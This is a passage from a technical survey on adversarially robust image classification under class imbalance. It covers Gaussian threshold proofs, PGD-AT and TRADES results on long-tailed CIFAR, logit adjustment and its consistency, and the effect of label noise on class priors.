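A cleverer classifier than a single threshold might seem able to escape the conflict. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, proved that none can in the Gaussian case. They consider two classes in any number of dimensions, with centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The attacker can move an input by a straight-line distance of up to $\epsilon$, which is less than the length of $\mu$. The classifier with the least robust error is then

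$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(x^{\top}\mu\,\big(1-\epsilon/\|\mu\|\big)-q/2\Big),\qquad q=\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the positive class's share of the data. In one dimension this is the robust threshold derived above.

The proof starts with an arbitrary classifier. An attack adds a border of width $\epsilon$ to the region where the classifier is wrong. Among regions with the same Gaussian probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) grows least. Dobriban and colleagues use this fact to replace any classifier with a flat boundary whose clean error and robust error are no higher. Finding the best flat boundary is then the one-dimensional problem with shifted centres.

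A single boundary minimises both clean and robust error when the classes are equal in size, but no classifier minimises both when they are unequal, however large the network or training set. The TRADES experiments still found a large trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10, which is balanced, so on real images the trade-off must have other causes, to which imbalance adds. The proof also assumes a limit on the straight-line distance (ℓ2 norm) that an attacker can move an input. CIFAR experiments instead limit the change to each colour value (ℓ∞ norm), and for that limit Dobriban and colleagues derived the best linear boundary.

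With three classes, the best robust classifier may never predict one of them. In their example, the classes have centres at $-\mu$, 0 and $\mu$ and make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. The classifier with the least clean error assigns an interval around 0 to the middle class. Never predicting that class gives a lower robust error, even though it is only slightly rarer than the others. The middle class has a boundary on each side, and an attacker can push its points across either one. They also found that a tiny change in the settings can make the best classifier switch between these two solutions. A vulnerable class could therefore disappear from a model's predictions suddenly instead of losing accuracy gradually.

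### Losses on CIFAR

Li and colleagues measured how much uneven class sizes reduce accuracy, using long-tailed versions of CIFAR with correct labels. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in percent at the best checkpoint.

| Imbalance ratio | PGD-AT, CIFAR-10 | TRADES, CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT, CIFAR-100 | TRADES, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.92 / 47.83 | 82.88 / 48.63 | 57.01 / 24.76 | 56.65 / 22.75 |
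| 0.1 | 72.27 / 35.31 | 64.46 / 34.65 | 42.59 / 14.85 | 39.41 / 16.23 |
| 0.05 | 65.88 / 31.79 | 55.84 / 30.63 | 38.47 / 12.89 | 34.38 / 14.03 |
| 0.02 | no convergence | no convergence | no convergence | no convergence |

On CIFAR-10, an imbalance ratio of 0.1 lowers PGD-AT's AutoAttack accuracy by 12.5 points. Making 60% of the labels wrong in a balanced training set lowers it by only 7 points at the best checkpoint. Part of the difference arises because the long-tailed set is smaller.

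The failures at 0.02 probably come from the training settings rather than the ratio itself. Wu and colleagues trained PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 at that ratio and got 62.33% clean and 28.15% AutoAttack accuracy. Even at 0.01, they got 56.72% and 25.97%. Their network was larger than the small ResNet that Li and colleagues used, but Zhao and colleagues also trained PGD-AT at 0.02 with that type of network.

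TRADES and PGD-AT have almost the same clean accuracy on balanced CIFAR-10. At an imbalance ratio of 0.05, TRADES has 10 points lower clean accuracy and is no more robust. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern at 0.01, where clean accuracy was 45.67% for TRADES and 56.72% for PGD-AT, while their AutoAttack accuracies differed by no more than 0.04 points. This is possibly because TRADES penalises any change in the prediction under attack, and a model can easily keep its predictions steady by always predicting a common class.

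A stronger attack during training also lowers clean accuracy, as the Gaussian model suggests. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps in training from 1 to 10 at an imbalance ratio of 0.02, clean accuracy fell from 64.94% to 57.61% and PGD-20 accuracy rose from 25.39% to 29.27%. A similar trade-off occurs with balanced data, so we can't tell from this result alone how much of the drop in clean accuracy comes from imbalance.

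### Natural error and boundary error

Robust error is the sum of clean error, which Wu and colleagues call natural error, and boundary error. The table splits their PGD-AT results on CIFAR-10 into these two parts, in percent. Robust error is measured under AutoAttack.

| Imbalance ratio | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.55 | 43.94 | 64.49 |
| 0.05 | 25.91 | 42.07 | 67.98 |
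| 0.02 | 37.67 | 34.18 | 71.85 |
| 0.01 | 43.28 | 30.75 | 74.03 |

As the imbalance grows, natural error more than doubles and boundary error falls. The same thing happens in the Gaussian model. When the threshold moves deep into the rare class, the classifier gets most points in that class wrong without any attack, and points in the common class are too far from the threshold for an attacker to change their predictions.

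Boundary error falls because fewer images are classified correctly, not because those images are harder to attack. The share of them still classified correctly under AutoAttack stays between 43% and 46% at all four ratios. In Li and colleagues' results, however, this share drops from 58% on balanced data to 49% at a ratio of 0.1, then stays level at a ratio of 0.05. The smaller training set may explain some of that drop.

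Most of the clean accuracy gained by correcting for class size disappears under attack, even though natural error accounts for the whole increase in robust error. When Wu and colleagues added such a correction to the training loss at a ratio of 0.02, clean accuracy rose by 12 points, from 62.33% to 74.46%, but AutoAttack accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, from 28.15% to 30.55%. Boundary error increased by almost 10 points.

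In the Gaussian example, moving the threshold from −2.30 to 0 improves clean accuracy by 29 points and accuracy under attack by 17 points, with each class weighted equally. The CIFAR images that become correctly classified after the correction are evidently much more vulnerable to attack than the corresponding points in the Gaussian example. The Gaussian calculation assumes exact knowledge of both distributions. A network trained on 100 truck images has much less information about trucks, and moving the decision boundary doesn't add any.

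### Gains for head classes, losses for tail classes

Average accuracy hides most of the loss on the smaller classes. On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 0.02, Zhao and colleagues found that PGD-AT had a PGD-20 accuracy of 26.28% over all ten classes but 13.19% over the smallest eight, which implies an average of about 79% for the largest two. Clean accuracy was 56.33% over all classes and 46.27% over the smallest eight, which implies about 97% for the largest two. They also report a gap for a wider network under AutoAttack, with 28.90% overall and 15.48% over the smallest eight, so the gap is not specific to PGD.

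"Tail" is a broad label for these eight classes. In CIFAR-10's usual order, they range from birds, with 2,096 training images, to trucks, with 100. Accuracy on the rarest classes is probably lower still.

*Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable figures for a wide network at two other imbalance ratios. When the ratio drops from 0.1 to 0.01, making the imbalance more severe, PGD-20 accuracy for PGD-AT falls from 35.07% to 25.18% over all classes and from 24.45% to 10.87% over the smallest eight. These averages imply that accuracy on the two largest classes rises from about 78% to about 82%, so more severe imbalance makes the head classes more robust.

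To separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of having less data, Wu and colleagues trained a model on a balanced set with as many images as the long-tailed one. This model was less accurate than one trained on the full dataset, by a similar amount in every class. The accuracy of the model trained on long-tailed data declined from head to tail classes on both clean and attacked images, and it was more robust on head classes than either balanced model.

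The cat class shows how much relative size matters. Cats are hard to classify robustly even in balanced CIFAR-10, where the network's internal representations of them overlap with those of other classes. In the long-tailed version with an imbalance ratio of 0.02, only 1,357 of the 5,000 cat images remain, yet accuracy on cats is higher than with the full dataset. Six classes, including dogs, are now smaller than the cat class, which makes the network more likely to predict "cat" when an image is ambiguous.

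Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy more for tail classes than for head classes. At an imbalance ratio of 0.02, Wu and colleagues got 77.16% clean accuracy from ordinary training and 62.33% from PGD-AT, and the gap between the two methods widened towards the tail. In the Gaussian model, only the rare class loses clean accuracy when the threshold moves from −1.15 to −2.30.

### Where attacked tail images go

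Under attack, tail images tend to be misclassified as head classes, especially those with similar internal representations. Zhao and colleagues found this by counting, for each true class, which classes a PGD-AT-style model predicts under attack on long-tailed CIFAR-10.

The formula for the attack's gradient suggests why. For a network whose last layer has one weight vector $W_i$ per class, Wu and colleagues write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image's internal features as

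$$\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,(W_i-W_y),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$ and $y$ is the label. Each wrong class pulls the features towards itself in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a model gives a truck image a probability of 50% for truck, 40% for automobile and 1.25% for each of the other eight classes. The pull towards automobile has 32 times the weight of the pull towards any other wrong class. A model that already favours head classes gives them higher probabilities, so the attack mostly heads towards them.

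The standard construction of long-tailed CIFAR-10 may exaggerate this pattern, because each of its two rarest classes resembles one of its two most common. The usual class order makes airplane and automobile the most common classes and ship and truck the rarest. Trucks look like automobiles, and ships often share a plain blue background with airplanes. Shuffling the classes before reducing their sizes would show how much the order matters.

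*Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that tail classes occupy a smaller region of the network's feature space than head classes, which biases the model towards head classes. This fits with the rare class getting only a small share of the line at both optimal thresholds, though a few hundred images would also spread over a smaller region simply because there are fewer of them.

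### A skewed objective and a moving target

Zhang, Guo and colleagues explain the damage through the training objective. Their analysis is the basis of RobustLT, a training method that gives rare classes a larger attack radius. They compare two versions of robust risk, the expected loss under attack. One weights the classes by their actual shares of the data, as PGD-AT does, and the other weights them equally. For $C$ classes, with class 1 the most common, the equal-weight risk minus the actual one is

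$$\sum_{i=2}^{C}\Big(\frac{1}{C}-P(y_i)\Big)\big(R_i-R_1\big),$$

where $P(y_i)$ is the share of class $i$ and $R_i$ is its robust risk. The skew disappears if the classes are equally common or equally robust. It is large when rare classes have much higher risk than the most common one.

In the Gaussian example, the rare class makes up 1/11 of the data. At a threshold of −2.30, its robust error is 96.4%, while that of the common class is 0.3%. The overall robust error is 9% with the training class proportions and 48% with equal class weights, a skew of $(1/2-1/11)\times 0.962$, or about 39 percentage points. At a threshold of 0, both classes have the same robust error, so the skew is zero. But that error is 31%, higher than the 9% training error at −2.30, so training moves the threshold away from 0.

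The second part of the analysis concerns the adversarial examples themselves. PGD-AT updates the model on examples made against its previous version. Once the weights change, the worst examples change too, and the model has not yet trained on the new ones. Zhang, Guo and colleagues measure this shift with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least average movement needed to turn one set of points into another. Their bound on the final model's robust risk with equal class weights has this form:

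$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\,(a_t+g_t)+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_1+\dots+r_t)\,d_t.$$

Here $T$ is the number of training steps, and $a_t$ is the updated model's loss on adversarial examples made against the previous model. $g_t$ is the extra loss on such examples when all classes have equal weight, and $d_t$ grows with the shift in the adversarial examples after step $t$. PGD-AT lowers $a_t$ directly but does not control $g_t$ or $d_t$.

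The case for the skew is stronger than for the shift. The shift also occurs in training on balanced data, and nothing in the formula makes it larger under imbalance. The bound holds for any non-negative weights $r_t$ that add up to $T$. Putting all the weight on the last step leaves only $a_T+g_T+d_T$, so earlier shifts need not affect the bound. If they matter, it is because they change which model training produces, an effect the theorem does not cover.

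Their two-class Gaussian model is sounder. It has many features, only some of which an attacker can reverse. With a single feature and the same attack radius for both classes, its optimal threshold is again $-s^2\log K/(2(m-e))$. They also prove that the class the threshold favours has both lower clean error and lower robust error.

Plots of adversarial examples from models trained on long-tailed CIFAR-10 suggest that imbalance distorts the examples. Those from tail classes covered a narrower range than they did when the attack radius depended on class size, and the narrowing was greater for plain PGD-AT than for a version that corrects for class size. The plots are weak evidence of how far the examples spread, because they use t-SNE, which flattens many dimensions into two and can distort distances. They are consistent with the gradient formula, in which a biased model steers attacks on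 tail images towards a few head classes.

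## Logit adjustment and the decision rule it aims at

Logit adjustment changes a classifier's scores to minimise balanced error instead of plain error. The adjustment follows from a short calculation with Bayes' rule.

### The rule with the least balanced error

Let a classifier $h$ assign each image $x$ to one of $C$ classes. Its balanced accuracy, which is 1 minus its balanced error, is the chance of recognising an image from a class, averaged over the classes:

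$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{y}\int P(x\,|\,y)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)=y]\,dx=\frac{1}{C}\int P\big(x\,|\,h(x)\big)\,dx.$$

Each image contributes only the term for the class that $h$ picks. The integral is therefore largest if $h$ picks, for every image, the class with the largest $P(x\,|\,y)$, the class most likely to produce that image. A network normally estimates $P(y\,|\,x)$, the probability of a class given the image. Bayes' rule connects the two:

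$$P(x\,|\,y)=\frac{P(y\,|\,x)\,P(x)}{P(y)}.$$

$P(x)$ is the same for every class, so the best choice is the class with the largest $P(y\,|\,x)/P(y)$, rather than the largest $P(y\,|\,x)$, which is best for plain error.

With two classes, the balanced rule predicts the rare class whenever its probability exceeds its share of the data. If 90% of images show automobiles and 10% show trucks, the rule predicts truck for an image with an 11% chance of being one. The rule misclassifies most such images, since most are automobiles. Predicting truck still gives a lower balanced error than predicting automobile, because a mistake on an automobile counts only a ninth as much as a mistake on a truck.

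### Two ways to apply the rule

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, describe two ways to build this rule into a neural network. The first leaves training alone and changes the prediction. If $f_y(x)$ is the logit for class $y$ and $\pi_y$ is the estimated class prior, usually the share of training labels, the prediction is

$$\arg\max_y\;\big[f_y(x)-\tau\log\pi_y\big].$$

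With $\tau=1$, this is the balanced rule, because a well-trained network's logits equal $\log P(y\,|\,x)$ plus a constant shared by all classes.

The second way changes the training loss and leaves the prediction alone:

$$-\log\frac{e^{f_y(x)+\tau\log\pi_y}}{\sum_{j}e^{f_j(x)+\tau\log\pi_j}}.$$

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, call the version with $\tau=1$ balanced softmax. They multiply each exponential by $n_j$, the number of images in class $j$, which gives the same loss because the total number of images cancels.

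The two formulas lead to the same predictions, although one subtracts the log prior and the other adds it. Suppose an image has a 70% chance of showing an automobile and a 30% chance of showing a truck.

| | Automobile | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Class prior | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability given the image | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Logit after ordinary training | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| Log prior | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| Logit minus log prior | −0.25 | 1.10 |

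An ordinary network predicts "automobile", but subtracting the log priors changes the prediction to "truck". With the adjusted loss, training fits the sum of the logit and the log prior to the log probability. For the truck, the logit plus −2.30 must equal −1.20, so the logit is 1.10. For the automobile, it is −0.25. The network now predicts "truck" without any correction (last row). These logits give the truck a probability of 79%, the probability it would have if the two classes were equally common.

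Using both forms together divides by the prior twice. In this example, the network would predict "truck" whenever the chance of a truck exceeded 1.2%. Menon and colleagues therefore expect the combination to do harm. Ren and colleagues found a similar problem when they combined balanced softmax with class-balanced sampling, which puts equal numbers of images from each class into every training batch. In the extreme case they analyse, the effective weight of a class is $1/n_j^2$ instead of $1/n_j$, and performance could get worse.

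With the adjusted loss, a training image from a rare class also needs a larger margin over a common class to reach the same loss. If a network gives automobile and truck the same logit, the ordinary loss is 0.69 for either label. With the adjustment, the loss is 2.30 if the label is "truck" and 0.11 if it is "automobile". The loss for a truck falls to 0.69 only when the truck logit exceeds the automobile logit by $\log 9$, about 2.2.

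### Fisher consistency

A loss is Fisher consistent for a type of error if the function with the least expected loss also has the least error of that type. The definition assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. The adjusted loss with $\tau=1$ is Fisher consistent for balanced error. Its expected value is lowest when $f_y(x)+\log\pi_y$ equals $\log P(y\,|\,x)$ plus a constant, so the class with the largest $f_y(x)$ is also the one with the largest $P(y\,|\,x)/\pi_y$.

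Menon and colleagues proved that this loss is one of a family of consistent losses. Each loss in the family is defined by a positive number $\delta_y$ for each class $y$. The loss on an example of class $y$ is multiplied by $\delta_y/\pi_y$ and requires a margin of $\log(\delta_j/\delta_y)$ against each other class $j$. Setting $\delta_y=\pi_y$ gives the adjusted loss. Setting $\delta_y=1$ gives an older method, which weights each example by $1/\pi_y$ and has no margins. Weighting has little effect on a network that fits every training example, because the weights then multiply losses close to zero. Adversarial training often leaves examples unfitted, so weights may matter more there.

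Some popular methods are not in this family. For example, Cao and colleagues' margin loss gives each class a margin that depends only on that class's size, and it is not consistent for balanced error. Dividing the logits by a power of the prior is not consistent either, because a rare class with a negative logit can never score higher than a class with a positive logit.

To test the theory, Menon and colleagues drew 10,000 points from two Gaussian classes, one of which made up 5% of the data. The best boundary for balanced error runs through the origin, halfway between the centres. Training with the adjusted loss produced a boundary very close to it, while ordinary training and two other margin losses did not. They then trained networks on images, without attacks. The table shows balanced error in percent, with an imbalance ratio of 0.01 for both CIFAR datasets.

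| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.16 | 61.64 | 38.66 |
| Adjusted prediction, $\tau=1$ | 22.60 | 58.24 | 33.98 |
| Adjusted prediction, best $\tau$ | 19.08 | 57.90 | 33.80 |
| Adjusted loss, $\tau=1$ | 22.33 | 56.11 | 33.64 |

On CIFAR-10, choosing the best $\tau$ lowers the error by another 3.5 points, although the theory recommends $\tau=1$. The likely reason is poor calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the images to which it gives a class a 70% probability, 70% belong to that class. Neural networks are often overconfident because their logits are too far apart. If every logit is twice as large as it should be, subtracting the log prior once corrects only half the bias, and $\tau$ should be 2. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues, 2022) treats calibration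 as necessary for unbiased predictions from logit adjustment, and finds that networks trained with balanced softmax are not calibrated by default.

The prior that a network learns may also differ from the label frequencies. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the learned prior from the model's average predictions and uses it for the adjustment instead. This raised the accuracy of a range of existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 points on long-tailed ImageNet and iNaturalist 2018.

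### Consistent for which error?

Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Scales*, proved that neither weighting the classes differently nor resampling the data is consistent. This doesn't contradict Menon and colleagues, because Cortes and colleagues have a different target: they aim to minimize plain error on data with the same imbalance as the training set. If an image has a 30% chance of showing a truck and a 70% chance of showing an automobile, the balanced rule predicts "truck" and is wrong 70% of the time, while predicting "automobile" would be wrong only 30% of the time.

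Cortes and colleagues shrink the classes in the test set as well as in the training set. On CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 0.01, cross-entropy reaches 70.05% accuracy and balanced softmax 65.36%. On CIFAR-10 the figures are 95.65% and 94.80%. Logit adjustment does about as well as cross-entropy on both datasets. They tuned each method's settings by cross-validation, which on skewed data would favour a small $\tau$. This may be why logit adjustment does not lose accuracy as balanced softmax does.

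The choice of target can reverse the direction of the correction. When a straight boundary can separate two classes and common examples outnumber rare ones by ten to one, Cao and colleagues' analysis gives the rare class a margin 1.8 times as wide as the common class's, whereas Cortes and colleagues' analysis makes the common class's margin wider, by a factor of 2.2. Papers on long-tailed adversarial training mostly report accuracy on balanced test sets, for which Menon and colleagues' target is appropriate.

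### The Gaussian thresholds return to zero

In the two-class Gaussian model of the previous section, the difference between the two ideal logits at a point $x$ is

$$\log K+\frac{2mx}{s^2}\quad\text{without an attack, and}\quad \log K+\frac{2(m-e)x}{s^2}\quad\text{with one.}$$

The log priors differ by $\log K$, so subtracting them leaves only the term with $x$, which is zero at $x=0$. The adjustment therefore moves both thresholds to 0, the robust one from −2.30 and the other from −1.15. The same subtraction moves the robust threshold twice as far because the attack halves the slope of the logit difference.

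In this model, a threshold of 0 also minimises the balanced error under attack, so logit adjustment succeeds completely. This depends on a special feature of the model, which is that the worst attack shifts each class by $e$ towards the other whatever the threshold. The attacked classes are therefore two fixed distributions, and the proof for clean data applies to them unchanged.

### Why the proof fails for attacks in general

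For most classifiers, the adversarial examples depend on the decision boundaries. Let $P_h(x'\,|\,y)$ be the distribution of attacked images from class $y$ when the attacker faces classifier $h$. The attack doesn't change the images' true classes, so the class prior stays the same. Applying Bayes' rule to the attacked images and picking the class with the largest $P_h(x'\,|\,y)$ gives the best response to attacks on $h$. But this rule is a new classifier, and an attacker who sees it will produce different images.

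The balanced rule for clean images can be the wrong one under attack. For example, suppose three equally common classes lie on a number line, with centres at −2, 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The log priors are equal, so logit adjustment changes nothing. The rule with the least balanced error on clean data predicts the middle class between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each point by up to 0.5.

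| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the middle class between −1 and 1 | 79% | 59% |
| Never predicts the middle class | 65% | 62% |

The second classifier misclassifies every point in the middle class but still has the higher balanced accuracy under attack. The same happens in Dobriban and colleagues' three-class example, where the middle class is slightly rarer, but imbalance is evidently not needed for this result.

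Putting the adjustment inside an adversarial training loss does not restore the guarantee. The clean-data proof optimizes the logits for each image separately. In adversarial training, the logits at one point affect the loss of every image that an attacker could move there, so the best logits at different points depend on each other.

Clean accuracy raises a further difficulty. Logit adjustment assumes that images of a given class have the same distribution in training and testing, and that only the class sizes differ. An adversarially trained network learns from attacked images, then has to classify unmodified ones. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, worked out what happens when this assumption fails. The correct adjustment then contains an additional term for each class,

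$$\log\frac{P_{\text{train}}(x\,|\,y)}{P_{\text{test}}(x\,|\,y)},$$

which nobody can estimate well for a class with few images. They saw the effect in a setting without attacks, when they retrained CLIP, a large pretrained image model, on long-tailed data. Retraining the whole network with the adjusted loss gave 46.4% accuracy on a dataset of places, while training only its final classifier gave 48.5%. Full retraining had lowered accuracy on the tail classes, whose training images no longer matched the test images in the network's internal features.

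Weighting each example by $1/\pi_y$ exactly cancels the class sizes, whatever the attacker does, so the weighted training loss is proportional to the adversarial loss averaged equally over classes. This makes weighting easier to justify than logit adjustment in adversarial training, but it doesn't mean weighting works better. *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* found large drops in performance on the common classes.

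### Low adversarial loss can hide high adversarial error

Even a perfectly weighted loss is only a surrogate for the error rate. The error rate changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly, and training uses a smoother loss such as cross-entropy instead. A surrogate is consistent if driving its expected value to the minimum always drives the error rate to its minimum too. The logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, is consistent without adversarial attacks but not under them.

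Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, give a short counterexample, adapted from earlier work. Two equally common classes are spread uniformly over the same ball, so the images contain no information about the class. The attacker can move any point in the ball to any other. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no classifier can do better. Another classifier gives a score of +0.01 at the centre of the ball and −0.01 everywhere else, where a positive score means the positive class. The attacker can move every point of the negative class to the centre and every point of the positive class away from it, so this classifier is wrong 100% of the time. Its adversarial logistic loss is 0.698, barely above the minimum of 0.693. Shrinking the scores towards zero brings the loss arbitrarily close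 to the minimum, but the error stays at 100%.

The same construction shows that the logit-adjusted loss can fail for any class sizes. Suppose 90% of the points are positive. Ordinary logistic loss is then lowest when every point has a score of 2.2, and a change of 0.01 does not flip any prediction. The adjustment subtracts the same 2.2, so the best score becomes 0, where the smallest change can flip the prediction. Balanced error under attack can again reach 100% even when the loss is almost minimal. Something similar may happen to real images that the adjustment moves just across a decision boundary. That would help explain why most of the clean accuracy gain that Wu and colleagues got from a class-size correction disappeared under attack.

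Researchers took several years to establish how general the problem is. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) argued against convex losses for linear models, because these losses favour scores near the boundary when the class is uncertain. (A loss is convex if its graph never bends downwards, as with the logistic loss.) *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extended the negative result to neural networks. In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022), Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues objected that these papers counted a score of exactly 0 as an error for both classes. They corrected the definition and still found that no convex loss is consistent.

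Frank and Niles-Weed then found the exact condition. If $\varphi(\alpha)$ is the loss at a score of $\alpha$ in favour of the correct class, and $\varphi$ is continuous and falls towards zero as $\alpha$ grows, the loss is consistent under attack if and only if

$$\inf_{\alpha}\;\frac{\varphi(\alpha)+\varphi(-\alpha)}{2}<\varphi(0).$$

In words, when the two classes are equally likely, a score that commits to either one must have a lower average loss than a score of 0. No convex loss meets this condition. The ordinary sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{\alpha})$, also fails, because its average loss in this case is one half at every score. This failure matters for noisy data because the sigmoid loss is known to tolerate label noise. Shifting it to $1/(1+e^{\alpha-c})$ with a positive $c$ makes it consistent, as Meunier and colleagues had conjectured. The ramp loss that equals 1 for scores below 0 and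 falls linearly to 0 at some positive score also meets the condition.

Despite these results, PGD-AT produces robust networks with cross-entropy in practice. Consistency requires success on every possible distribution, and the counterexample uses classes that are impossible to tell apart. The ramp loss is consistent, but it is flat for misclassified examples, so gradient descent cannot learn from them. Consistency also describes only a limit, and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) notes that the work characterising it does not describe how fast the error falls as the loss does. The theorems above cover two classes, so for ten classes and a logit-adjusted loss the evidence has to come from experiments.

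### Wrong labels distort the prior

Logit adjustment needs the class prior, and with noisy data the label counts give the wrong one. For example, long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 0.02 has 100 truck images. If 40% of all labels are replaced at random by other classes, about 678 images are labeled "truck", but only 60 of them show trucks. About 3,400 are labeled "airplane", the most common label. The ratio calculated from the labels is then 0.2, ten times the true ratio, so the classes appear more balanced than they are.

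With two classes, this error turns out to be harmless. Let the noise rate $r$ be below one half and the same for both classes. If the true probability of a truck given the image is $p$, the probability that its noisy label is "truck" is

$$\tilde p=(1-r)p+r(1-p)=(1-2r)p+r.$$

The same formula turns the true prior $\pi$ into the noisy prior $\tilde\pi$. The balanced rule predicts "truck" if $p>\pi$, which holds exactly when $\tilde p>\tilde\pi$. A network that learns the noisy probabilities accurately and adjusts them by the noisy prior therefore makes the same decision as the balanced rule on every image.

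Correcting only the prior or only the probabilities for label noise gives the wrong decision rule. Suppose that 10% of images show trucks and the noise rate is 0.2. The noisy prior for trucks is then 0.26, and the noisy probability of "truck" is at least 0.2 for every image. Using the true prior of 0.1 as the threshold for these noisy probabilities therefore classifies every image as a truck. Correcting the probabilities but keeping the noisy prior raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.26, which misses many trucks.

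With three classes, even the matched pair can fail. For example, an image might have true class probabilities of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, with class priors of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Symmetric noise at a rate of 0.4 changes 20% of each class's labels to each of the other two classes. The noisy probabilities are then 0.4, 0.34 and 0.26, and the noisy priors are 0.52, 0.26 and 0.22. The table shows each probability divided by the prior.

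| Probabilities | Priors | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.63 | 2.33 | 3.00 | Class 3 |
| Noisy | Noisy | 0.77 | 1.31 | 1.18 | Class 2 |
| True | Noisy | 0.96 | 1.35 | 0.68 | Class 2 |
| Noisy | True | 0.50 | 2.27 | 5.20 | Class 3 |

The correct choice is class 3, but noisy probabilities with noisy priors give class 2. The rule in the last row is right only by accident, because it would choose class 3 for practically any image. The noisy probability of class 3 never falls below 0.2, so its ratio is always at least 4, and neither of the other classes can have a ratio above 4.

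The matched pair fails because noise dilutes the evidence for rare classes most. For $C$ classes, let $b=r/(C-1)$ be the chance that an image gets one particular wrong label, and let $a=1-r-b$. Then

$$\frac{\tilde p_i}{\tilde\pi_i}=\frac{a\pi_i}{a\pi_i+b}\cdot\frac{p_i}{\pi_i}+\frac{b}{a\pi_i+b}\cdot 1.$$

The noisy ratio is a weighted average of the true ratio and 1. The true ratio gets 9% of the weight for class 3, which lowers the ratio from 3.00 to 1.18, and 23% for class 2. With two classes, one ratio is above 1 and the other below, so moving both towards 1 cannot change their order. With three or more classes, two ratios can lie above 1, and the larger can fall below the other if its true ratio gets less weight.

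With a known noise rate, one could in principle reverse the formula and recover the true probabilities. In the example, though, an error of 0.01 in the noisy probability of class 3 becomes an error of 0.025 in the true probability, and dividing by the prior of 0.05 raises it to 0.5 in the ratio. Small estimation errors for rare classes could therefore easily change the predicted class. It is safer to correct the labels and calculate the prior from the corrected labels.

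### Noisy long-tailed data without attacks

The same problem arises in ordinary training, where an early method used the noisy prior without correcting it. In *Learning from Long-Tailed Data with Noisy Labels*, Karthik, Revaud and Chidlovskii (2021) first trained a network on images without labels. They then trained its last layers with both logit adjustment by the observed label frequencies and a loss that reduces the influence of high-loss examples, many of which have wrong labels. On long-tailed CIFAR with symmetric noise, the combination almost always beat either measure alone and sometimes beat cross-entropy by more than 10 points, so an imperfect prior can still be useful. Much of the benefit came from the first stage, because label noise cannot affect features learned without labels. On CIFAR-100 with a noise rate of 0.6 and an imbalance ratio of 0.1, the two-stage method beat training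 from scratch with the same losses by 24 points.

Average gains can hide losses for particular classes. *Fairness Improves Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared several remedies, including logit adjustment and losses designed for noisy labels, with cross-entropy on each class of CIFAR-100, at a noise rate of 0.2 and an imbalance ratio of 0.01. The remedies helped some classes and hurt others. Label smoothing, for instance, reduced accuracy almost to zero on the classes where cross-entropy already did poorly.

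Knowing the true prior did not help in a related problem, which is consistent with the calculation with trucks. In *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied images that each come with a set of possible labels, only one of which is correct, so the network has to work out the correct label as it learns. Adjusting the logits by the true class prior throughout training made the network predict tail classes too often and perform worse than with no adjustment. Early in training, the network's guesses about the labels were much less skewed than the true classes, so the full correction was too strong. Their method instead estimates the prior from the network's current predictions and updates that estimate as the labels become clearer.

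Chen, Du and colleagues, in *Robust Logit Adjustment for Learning with Long-Tailed Noisy Data*, correct the labels and the prior together. Each image gets a new soft label,

$$y^*=w\,\tilde y+(1-w)\,\hat y,$$

where $\tilde y$ is the given label, $\hat y$ is the network's prediction, and $w$ is the estimated probability that the given label is right. To find $w$, they split the training images into a low-loss and a high-loss group, on the assumption that wrong labels have higher losses. Correctly labelled tail images also have high losses, so they first reweight the losses by class size. The prior starts as the noisy label frequencies, and after each batch it moves a little towards the average of the new labels. The loss then uses the new labels and the new prior. This improved accuracy by up to 13 points on noisy long-tailed CIFAR and by up to 1.6 points on two datasets with real label errors.

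Their estimated class sizes still came out more even than the true ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the rebalancing, and the truck example shows how it can happen. A network trained with the adjusted loss gives the image a 79% probability of being a truck, although the true chance is 30%. Using such predictions as labels marks too many images as trucks, so the estimated prior for trucks is too high. Adding the log prior back to the logits before relabelling would remove this bias. OAT instead uses a second network to supply both the corrected labels and the estimated prior.

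## Logit-adjusted adversarial training on long-tailed data

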